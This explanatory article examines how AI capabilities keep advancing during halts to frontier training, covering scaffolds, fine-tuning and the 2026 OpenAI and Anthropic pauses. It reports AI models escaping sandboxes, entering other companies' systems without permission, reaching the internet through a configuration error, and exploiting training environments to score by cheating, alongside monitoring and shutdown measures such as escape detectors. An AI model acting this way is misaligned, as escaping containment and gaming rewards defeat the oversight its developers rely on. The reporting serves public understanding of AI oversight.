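# AI progress that continues after a halt to frontier training

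## What a training halt stops and what it leaves running

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, produce each new generation in training runs that use very large numbers of specialised chips for months. A training halt stops new runs of this kind, at one company or at all of them. Its supporters see it as a way to gain time when models acquire dangerous abilities faster than their makers learn to control them.

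AI progress continues after a training halt begins. Existing models remain in use, engineers find ways to get more out of them, and researchers keep looking for better algorithms, with growing help from those models. Residual progress means the capability gains that a training halt does not prevent. Its size depends on how companies make and use models, and on how much of that work the halt covers.

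### How companies make and use a frontier model

Work on a new model starts with pre-training. The developer runs a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, over an enormous body of text. The network predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training software adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes this as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. Pre-training produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but mostly continues whatever text it receives.

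Post-training turns the base model into a usable assistant. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training reinforces whatever earned a high score. Staff then evaluate the model's skills and dangerous abilities. The company's own researchers and programmers often use it before anyone outside does, and release to customers comes last. Inference is running a trained model to get output from it, for staff or for customers.

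In November 2026 OpenAI published the perplexity of its models, a measure of how well they predict the next token and so of how well pre-training went. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same score, though they were released almost three years apart. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI commentator, concluded in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The data come from one company and a small sample of test text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. If Mowshowitz is right, a halt to pre-training alone would have missed the main source of OpenAI's gains in those years. Such a halt would slow progress more now, because pre-training has been improving again since GPT-5.3.

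### What a halt may cover

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes fixed checkpoints for a hypothetical US government programme. A board would have to vote before pre-training, before post-training, before internal use, and whenever staff wanted to give a model access to more systems, data or computing power. A halt can fall at any of these points, and work on models already past that point continues.

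AI companies have halted different parts of model development. Anthropic delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, while smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News. *The Law of Stop* (2026) records that in April the company had frozen the production environments in which its models practise tasks for reinforcement learning, a part of post-training. OpenAI went further on 25 September 2026 and suspended training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most powerful models. Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (2026) notes that the company released a new model four days later.

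In its widest sense, a halt covers research as well as training. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants companies to pause all AI research and development as soon as possible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects that in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic was holding back a pre-training run that same month.

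| What the halt covers | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | New base models | Post-training of existing base models, all inference, research |
| Pre-training and post-training | New base models and new versions of old ones | Better software around the models, all inference, small experiments |
| All training, evaluation and tool-using inference of the top models | Also the work those models do as agents | Use of weaker models, research by people |
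| AI research and development as a whole | Also experiments and AI-assisted research | Service to customers with existing models |
| Release only | Customers' access to new models | All development |

The table includes release delays because the public easily mistakes them for a halt. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes them from limits on computing power or automated research, arguing that holding back a finished model does not slow the growth of capabilities.

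Company promises and draft laws seldom specify what a halt would cover. OpenAI's safety framework commits the company to "halt further development" once a model reaches the highest risk level, until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its model Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, but development continued, as *The Law of Stop* points out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) says Meta clearly commits to stopping development at a critical threshold but should give more detail on how it would do so.

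California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, defined a full shutdown as stopping the training run, the model itself and every derivative under the developer's control. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that reached the US House in July 2026, would let the government order a company to stop inference. Neither provision covers research on new algorithms.

### The first weeks after the runs stop

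Suppose the board of an imaginary company, Arden, votes on a Monday to stop all frontier training, both pre-training and post-training, and the runs are off by that evening. Hastings-Woodhouse calls pausing a single run technically uncomplicated and expects the delay to come from the permissions. OpenAI has built a system, Control Room, that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the software that runs the models must get permission from Control Room before producing an answer, and is refused if staff have stopped the job.

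On Tuesday Arden's customers notice nothing, because the released models answer as they did before. Inside the company, the programmers are using a stronger model that finished training a month earlier and that no customer has seen. Such a gap is realistic. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the news outlet Axios that their companies' unreleased models surpass every released one in mathematics, science and AI research.

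In the second week the engineers work on the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a way to check its work. They connect the model to a better search tool, rewrite its instructions, and have it produce ten answers and keep the best. This is elicitation, the effort to get the best performance from a trained model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sorts such improvements into tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. Prompts and most scaffolds need no training. Teaching a model to use a new tool may take a fine-tuning run that costs a thousandth of what pre-training cost, and Arden's lawyers now have to decide whether the board's order forbids such a run.

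Much of researchers' work can continue during a halt to frontier training because it consists of testing ideas on small models. Teams can still try new training methods or work on quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits so that the same chips can run more copies.

The halt also frees the chips that the big runs had used. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative budget for an AI company in which 64% of computing power goes to research and development on capabilities and 19% to customers. It proposes that regulators push the capabilities share down to 19% and let the customer share rise to 51%. Arden is under no such rule, so it can sell the freed capacity, give it to its researchers for more experiments, or run more copies of its best model to do research.

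That last option could have a very large effect. In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Tom Davidson, the lead author of the study of cheap improvements, estimated that the chips needed to train an AI able to replace human researchers could afterwards run it at 40 million forward passes per second (each pass produces one token). Even if an early system needed a thousand passes to match one second of human work, as he said it might, the chips would do the work of 40,000 people working around the clock. Arden's model can't replace human researchers, but its freed chips can run a great many copies of it.

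The story contains five sources of residual progress:

- Engineers find better tools, prompts and scaffolds for models that already exist.
- Spare chips let a model spend more inference on each task, by thinking longer or by trying more answers.
- Light fine-tuning adds skills to an existing model, where the halt permits it.
- Researchers discover better algorithms through experiments far smaller than a frontier run.
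- Trained models do part of the research themselves and so speed up the rest.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that training compute, the computing power used in the largest runs, has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year, and Anthropic informally estimates that improvements after pre-training add another factor of three. Together these multiply to about 40-fold a year, and growth in training compute accounts for only about two fifths of that on a logarithmic scale.

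Three fifths is not a reliable estimate of how much progress would survive a halt. The compute figure is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 11.8 for 2022 to 2024, and the other two rates come from a period when models kept growing. Davidson and colleagues observed that many later improvements work only once a model is large enough. A halt that freezes model size may therefore slow those improvements too.

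### Gains that run out, gains that continue and gains that wait

Some kinds of progress last longer than others after a halt, and one-off gains run out. Suppose Arden's model writes programs but has never been able to run them, and an engineer gives it a tool that runs them and returns the error messages. Its programs improve immediately, but the tool can provide that gain only once. A model that has been in use for a year has probably already received most of the easy additions, while one that finished training the week before the halt may have many still to come.

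A continuing gain accumulates for as long as the halt lasts. Each month that Arden's quantization team and its colleagues make the model a little cheaper to run, the company can let it think a little longer about each problem. The monthly gains may shrink as the good ideas run out, but they have no set end point.

Gains stored during a halt raise capability only when someone trains a new model. If Arden's researchers find a pre-training method that needs a third of the usual computation, it won't improve any of Arden's systems while the halt lasts. The first run after the halt, on the same chips, will have the effect of a run three times its size using the old method.

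Whether a discovery improves models during a halt can depend on which kinds of training the halt covers. If the halt covers only pre-training, a better recipe for reinforcement learning raises capability within weeks, because the company can apply it to a base model it already has. If the halt covers all training, the company can't use the recipe until the halt ends.

### Effective latency and how to measure it

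Effective latency is the time from the decision to halt until training stops, plus the residual progress, measured in months of progress at the pace before the halt. If Arden's runs end a day after the decision and its systems then improve by as much as they normally would in three months, the effective latency is three months and a day. Stored gains do not count towards it while the halt lasts, but continuing gains do, so the figure grows with the length of the halt and any estimate has to include the date it applies to.

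AI systems keep improving after a training halt, so their capability on the day of the order is a poor guide to how capable they will be when progress stops. If a government considers a certain level intolerable and orders a halt when a model reaches it, systems will exceed that level some months later. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer, with protective measures that take effect below the level considered hazardous.

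Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that companies agree on a common capability limit, gauged by a combination of measures that includes perplexity. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that improvements made after pre-training can raise a model's capability without changing its pre-training perplexity.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon are useful for converting the progress that continues after a halt into months. The ECI, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. The time horizon, from the evaluation group METR, is the length of the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for them.

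The third, the compute-equivalent gain, comes from Davidson and colleagues and suits single improvements. One measures how well a model performs with the improvement, estimates how much training compute a model without it would need to do equally well, and divides that by the compute used to train the original model. A gain of five means the improvement was worth a fivefold larger training run. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain for Toolformer, a small model that its developers had fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, and GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. That figure is a poor guide to tasks for which a calculator or a search engine is no help, whereas a larger training run tends to improve a model on almost all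 tasks.

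## The training pauses of 2026 and the work that went on during them

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their model development in 2026. These pauses are real cases to compare with the imaginary company Arden. Each company chose to pause and decided when to resume. Most of what outsiders know comes from the companies' announcements, which give exact dates for some steps and none for others.

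### OpenAI in July and August

In July, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. OpenAI first restricted inference in its research clusters, the linked chips on which staff run experiments. It paused every frontier model run there that could execute code or reach the internet through a tool. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI soon restored a restricted way to execute code and then decided job by job what could resume.

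OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while engineers strengthened the research environments and extended the monitoring. It gave no start date, but the 18 August post describes the pause as over, so it probably began by 4 August. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), the company had never before paused any part of its development over safety concerns.

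OpenAI held its largest planned reinforcement-learning run for longer. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the run restarted on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs then. If the hold began with the two-week pause, the large run was delayed by at least 24 days.

OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and evaluations throughout, partly to learn how its models behaved before it resumed the large run. Other research and work on customer products continued too, Forlini reports. Some training and evaluation of Astra already met the new security standard and went ahead. A significant number of Astra jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to safer environments, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend.)

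The pause was short, but it affected part of post-training, which Mowshowitz credits with most of OpenAI's gains up to late 2025. Researchers could still test new training ideas on smaller models, though the security measures probably slowed them. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers, which leaves fewer chips for experiments. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint and moved the engineers to securing its systems.

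### OpenAI in September

OpenAI announced its next pause on 25 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This pause was wider, covering evaluation and tool-using inference as well as training. Business Day reported that the company promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI added that it expected to pause again as AI develops.

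The pause lasted 11 days by OpenAI's count. In a 23 October post, which The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes at length, the company wrote that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference of its frontier models on 1 October. That puts the start at 20 September, five days before the announcement. OpenAI may have counted from a narrower stop that it widened during the week. The phrase "internal inference" suggests that the pause applied inside the company and did not affect service to customers.

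This pause restricted residual progress more than the August one did. Improving the scaffold around a model and testing how well the model performs with more inference both require running it with tools. Both kinds of work on OpenAI's most capable models should therefore have stopped for the length of the pause.

Security testing continued during the pause, with OpenAI setting teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted research environments. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune, the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in OpenAI's own services, moved between systems and reached the live internet. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before it resumed training. The agents did skilled technical work even though the pause was meant to contain them, and a halt that allows security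 work will probably have to allow some skilled work by agents too.

OpenAI describes these measures as a way of slowing down. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 14 September that pacing does not mean stopping and that progress would remain fast, though slower than it could be, according to Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, lists pausing internal training and holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra among its methods of pacing. *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman and Brockman published on 30 November, calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

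### Anthropic from April to August

By spring, Anthropic was producing practice environments for reinforcement learning faster than it could check them, and some let a model earn a high score by cheating. In April it therefore froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month, its first stop of the year, as it explained on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

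The freeze interrupted the supply of new training material, but Anthropic did not report stopping any training runs. Staff spent the month rebuilding the software and repairing existing environments, and they flagged problems in more than 10% of those in production use. Better environments should make later runs more effective, so the freeze probably produced a small, delayed gain.

In the same month Anthropic began a company-wide security effort, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, taking some researchers off pre-training and reinforcement learning, and pausing most new product features. Each team had to meet set criteria before it could return to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. Product teams build much of the scaffold, the software around a model, so the effort may have slowed improvements to that as well.

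Anthropic began another pause in the summer, after its Claude models entered real computer systems without permission during security tests. For several weeks, it stopped training its unreleased models in higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, until it had built an automatic detector for escape attempts. It also paused external cybersecurity evaluations of those models and, briefly, its internal ones. By 31 August the evaluations and most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still paused pending a manual review or a better detector. Anthropic did not say what share of its training the paused environments made up.

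### Anthropic from November to January

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed its next pre-training run from November to January. The company wanted time to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work, and was not responding to a security incident, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company moved staff to security and monitoring in the meantime, and that they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

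While smaller pre-training research continued, the company delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, paused the general release of new ones, and adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The loss of capability may be less than six weeks' worth, because post-training of existing base models can continue and the January run can use whatever researchers have learned from the small experiments.

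### What each pause covered

The table lists the pauses by activity. "No stop announced" means that the company did not list the activity among those it paused. This is weaker evidence that the work continued than a statement saying so.

| Pause | Pre-training | Reinforcement learning | Evaluation | Internal use | Research | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to August | No stop announced | Two-week stop on latest models for deployment; largest run on hold until 28 August | Smaller evaluations continued; some Astra evaluations waited | Runs with code or internet tools stopped in research clusters, then resumed job by job | Continued, with smaller training runs | Continued; Astra's release delayed |
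| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Stopped for the most capable models | Stopped for the most capable models | Stopped for the most capable models | Tool-using inference stopped for the most capable models; agents tested security | No stop announced for work on weaker models | Continued; GPT-6.1 Astra held back |
| Anthropic, April to early summer | Some researchers moved to security | Changes to environments frozen for about a month | No stop announced | No stop announced | Some researchers moved to security | Most new features paused |
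| Anthropic, summer | No stop announced | Higher-risk environments paused for several weeks | External cyber evaluations paused, internal ones briefly | No stop announced; monitoring extended | No stop announced | No stop announced |
| Anthropic, November to January | Next model's run delayed by at least six weeks | No stop announced | No stop announced | Full use of one model pushed back | Smaller pre-training research continued | Existing models still on sale; general release of new frontier models on hold |

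Both companies kept their existing models available to customers and continued some of their research. Both stopped some reinforcement learning, probably because during that training unfinished models act in environments they might escape from. Security concerns shaped these choices. A government that ordered a halt to slow capabilities could choose quite different activities to stop, so the table is better evidence of what companies prefer to keep running than of what would continue under a mandatory halt.

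### The models released in the meantime

OpenAI launched Astra in early September, a few days after it restarted the large reinforcement-learning run. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September customers were using the model so heavily that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. When a training halt frees chips at a company this short of them, the company can immediately use them to serve customers, so it may put fewer into research than a company with spare capacity would.

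OpenAI released another model on 29 September, while the wider pause was still in force. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the month it had originally planned to start pre-training the next model. Anthropic's release dates come from techtrenches.dev, a software engineer's blog. Google, which had joined neither company's pause, announced Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model on 30 September, according to 9to5Google.

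These releases show that new products can keep coming out for weeks or even months after a pause begins. They are weak evidence about whether the pause slowed development, because a model released during a pause may have finished most of its training beforehand.

### Whether outsiders can check a pause

The techtrenches blog objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training starts. Anthropic is the only source for the plan and the delay, and it alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough. A company could in principle announce a delay to a run that was never going to start on time.

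Some earlier evidence for the delay comes from the prospectus for Anthropic's share listing, which the company filed on 26 October. Among the risks to investors, it stated that it had "recently" chosen to delay pre-training of a new frontier base model "for more than a month" to protect its weights against theft. It also warned that safety measures could slow its capability gains relative to competitors and cost it revenue. The blogger complains that Anthropic presented the delay to investors as a risk and, after the shares began trading on 19 November, to the public as leadership on safety. He still accepts that some delay took place, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

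That argument is sound on one point. Anthropic described the delay before November began, so it did not invent the story for the essay. But the passages he quotes give no planned start date, and a reader of the prospectus could not have worked out whether the company later kept to its schedule.

The public learned about most of the other pauses late. OpenAI described its two-week stop when it was apparently already over. The company resumed training on 1 October but disclosed this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). However, OpenAI announced the wider September pause while it was under way.

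Anthropic's summer pause is stranger because the company's position was that its guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Axios reported this position on 19 August in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused part of its own reinforcement learning for several weeks, a period that probably overlapped with OpenAI's pause. It said it needed the time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models run (Mills and Sabin, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

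Anthropic had once committed to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February, according to Axios in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Outsiders therefore had no published condition for judging whether Anthropic should pause or when a pause should end.

Evaluators who work inside a company could check more. Amodei's September essay proposed that companies give evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic has since begun working with some. METR spent 12 August to 29 October inside Anthropic studying how fast its models were improving, so such access is possible. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and the public still depends on what the company lets evaluators publish. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another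 AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in the company's internal safeguards during a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had repaired all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

To confirm a delay, an evaluator would need the company's original training schedule and records of what the chips ran. Anthropic has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" across the industry. Its own delay would be a natural first test if it gave an outside evaluator that schedule and those records.

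### The missing measurements

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published capability scores from just before and just after a pause. Such scores would directly measure residual progress. The company would test its best internal model with the best available scaffold on the day the pause began, then repeat the tests on the last day of the pause with its best model and scaffold at that point.

Even with those figures, the pauses of 2026 would be hard to interpret. Eleven days or two weeks is a short time to detect a change in the pace of progress. Both companies also moved engineers to security work, so a slowdown could be due to the missing staff as much as the missing training runs. OpenAI's September pause covered evaluation, so the company could not have run many of the necessary tests on its most capable models without breaking the pause.

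METR's study comes closest to showing how a pause affects progress, because it measured the pace at Anthropic, which had paused some of its training. METR concluded that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before. But comparing Anthropic's recent pace with an earlier one cannot separate the effect of a few weeks' partial pause from everything else that changed in between.

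## Getting more from a model that is already trained

Experiments that start from the same trained model and change something else are the more informative evidence of how much a finished model improves during a training halt, because the pauses of 2026 do not show this. Engineers can train the model a little more, rewrite the software and instructions around it, or let it use more computing power on each task. These methods differ greatly in cost, and a training halt stops only some of them.

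### Gains measured in training compute

Davidson and colleagues compare such improvements by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match an improvement. They took all their numbers from published papers and could rarely calculate the gain exactly, so they usually looked for a small model with the improvement that beat a larger model without it. In one case, a model with 6 billion weights wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a fine-tuned copy, the verifier, picked the one it rated most likely to be correct. Together they outscored a model with 175 billion weights that answered directly. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26.

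When researchers had no pair of models to compare directly, they extrapolated how much extra training compute would match an improvement. For example, another team had trained a verifier on human judgments of every reasoning step instead of the final answer alone, which raised the score by 8 percentage points. In the same experiments, about 200 times more training compute had raised the score by 20 points. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, the better verifier raised the score as much as roughly eight times the compute would have (200^(8/20)).

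Most of the improvements in the study helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some helped more than a twentyfold increase would have. Any fine-tuning they needed usually used less than 1% of the original training compute, though some of the improvements made each answer far more expensive to produce. The table gives one example of each of the study's five types of improvement.

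| Improvement | Type | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser (WebGPT) | Tools | Over 13 on a question-answering test | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | Prompting | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
| Agent that searches, tests and reflects (LATS) | Scaffolding | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times higher |
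| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | Choosing among solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | Better data | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on mathematics tests | About 10% | Unchanged |

Several of the 2023 study's figures are probably too high. Its estimate for step-by-step reasoning came from PaLM, which had received too little training for its size, and this made extra training compute look less useful than it is. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains when they repeated the calculation with data from newer models. Researchers also tend to publish the tests on which their method does best.

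A very large gain can just mean that more training compute hardly helps on that test. The extrapolation gave one combination of fine-tuning and voting a gain of 1.2 million on a set of mathematics problems. Davidson and colleagues found some of these estimates implausible. They also expected the combined gain from several improvements to be much smaller than the product of their separate gains.

The measure works worst for agents. A language model on its own cannot run programs or browse the web, so no amount of extra training compute would let it match an agent that can. The gain therefore has no meaningful value. Much of the work of 2025 and 2026 concerns agents, and the recent experiments described below report benchmark points and dollars instead.

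### More training for an existing model

Further reinforcement learning on an existing base model is the closest of these methods to ordinary model development. It requires practice tasks, a way to score attempts, and enough chips for the model to make a great many attempts. The training changes the weights, so it produces a new model from the existing base.

An early example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by fine-tuning GPT-3 on about 13,000 human demonstrations of following instructions, then using reinforcement learning to favour the kinds of answers that people preferred. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this took about 0.3% of the compute used for pre-training. The gain was over 3,900 when measured by how often people preferred the model's answers, but the training had optimised for that preference. The gain was over 130 on a few language tests, and there was none on many others.

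The large run that OpenAI held back until 28 August shows that reinforcement learning has since become a major undertaking in its own right. If Mowshowitz is right about how much of OpenAI's progress came from post-training, this method has the most room for improvement.

Some systems combine further training with changes to the scaffold. *SIA* (2026) describes one that rewrites its scaffold until the improvements level off, then updates the weights of the same model. The design is based on the assumption that training can still improve the system when scaffold changes no longer do.

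Models can also generate their own training data. In one study that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, a model wrote programming puzzles and solutions, a Python interpreter checked the solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the correct ones. This took about 0.04% of the original training compute and produced a gain of more than 22, although the baseline model had received no fine-tuning for programming.

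A small model can learn from the answers of a larger one. This lets smaller models catch up but cannot improve the best model, because there is no better model for it to learn from.

A halt to pre-training alone leaves all of this running, and a halt that also covers post-training stops it.

Fine-tuning a model to use a tool is a smaller job. Developers collect examples of the tool in use, train the model on them briefly, and connect the tool. WebGPT, in the table above, learned to browse from about 6,200 human demonstrations. The gains are narrow. Toolformer could call on a translation system but translated no better than models without tools. Another team added a searchable store of text to a finished model, using less than 3.3% of the pre-training compute. The gain in predicting the next word ranged from almost nothing to 43, depending on the text.

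An order to stop all training would forbid small fine-tuning runs, but a regulator might not notice them. Davidson and colleagues point out that monitoring for the use of very many chips would miss these runs.

### Scaffolds and prompts

Changes to the scaffold do not alter the model's weights, so a halt to training does not cover them. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes these changes as typically fast, reversible and specific to a task. They take engineers' time and sometimes extra inference.

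A result from September 2026 shows how much a scaffold can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. Its organiser, the research group ARC Prize, tested GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds and published the scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. The table shows each run's score and total cost at six settings for how much the model reasons.

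| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

On the games that Astra solved with both scaffolds, it used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times faster with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points more with no extra reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

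OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens.

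These jumps are a poor guide to progress during a halt. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, already used both settings, so OpenAI's customers had the benefit before anyone changed the test. ARC Prize keeps its Standard harness plain to compare models on equal terms, so the jumps measure how much a plain scaffold understates a model's ability. Progress during a halt would be the improvement over the best scaffold in use when it began, which is probably much smaller than these jumps.

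Strands Agents, which makes an open-source scaffold, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with its software, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The same caution applies, because Strands Agents tested its own product and the official score again comes from a plain scaffold.

Scaffolds also affect the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which describes the method behind the index, notes that the results collected from outside Epoch AI generally did not use the same scaffold for different models. A model tested in a better scaffold can therefore look like a better model.

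Prompting is the easiest change to make, because it alters only the text that the model receives. In 2022 researchers found that a few worked examples of step-by-step reasoning could improve PaLM's mathematics more than a ninefold increase in model size did. This required no training, but it made the answers up to ten times longer. Reasoning models now work through problems at length without such a prompt, so training already provides much of this gain. People could keep writing better prompts unless inference was also shut off.

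### Scaffolds that models rewrite themselves

Since 2026, researchers have increasingly had models improve their own scaffolds. The model reads records of its past attempts, looks for failures the scaffold caused, and edits the scaffold's code. A company under a training halt could do this with very few staff.

Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, gave four models a 49-line scaffold with a short prompt, a tool for running commands and a loop. In each of five rounds, a model attempted 60 tasks from five benchmarks. The same model, running in the same scaffold, then read the full records and rewrote the scaffold as it saw fit. Xu limited how many lines it could add per round, from 500 in the first to 100 in the last, and accepted any version that ran without errors. He measured the results on tasks the models had not seen during the process.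 The table compares the average success rates with those for Claude Code or Codex, scaffolds that engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI built.

| Model | 49-line scaffold | Engineers' scaffold | Scaffold the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7% | 59.6% | 60.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2% | 54.3% | 55.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5% | 54.8% | 37.2% |

GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol each gained about 5 points and ended with about the same score as the engineers' scaffold. Their differences between the last two columns, 0.1 and 1.1 points, are too small to distinguish from chance. So frontier models can rebuild in five rounds roughly what engineers have already built, but the experiment provides little evidence that they can improve on it. During a halt, a company that already has a good scaffold would gain close to the difference between those two columns.

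Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain came from runs that had previously crashed or run out of time. Its score rose from 34% to 90% on a benchmark outside the original five, which involves searching a large collection of documents. The 49-line scaffold had passed on search results that exceeded the model's input limit, and the new one truncated them. Fixing a fault like that produces a gain only once. GLM-5.3's result is more interesting because more than half of its gain came from runs that had previously ended in a wrong answer.

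The weaker models did worse. GPT-5.6 Luna added code that deleted old messages to save space, which also deleted the user's requests in tasks that had a user. Luna misread the resulting long runs as pointless repetition and cut the history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000. Xu had no step that compared the new version's score with the old one's, so the mistake went undetected.

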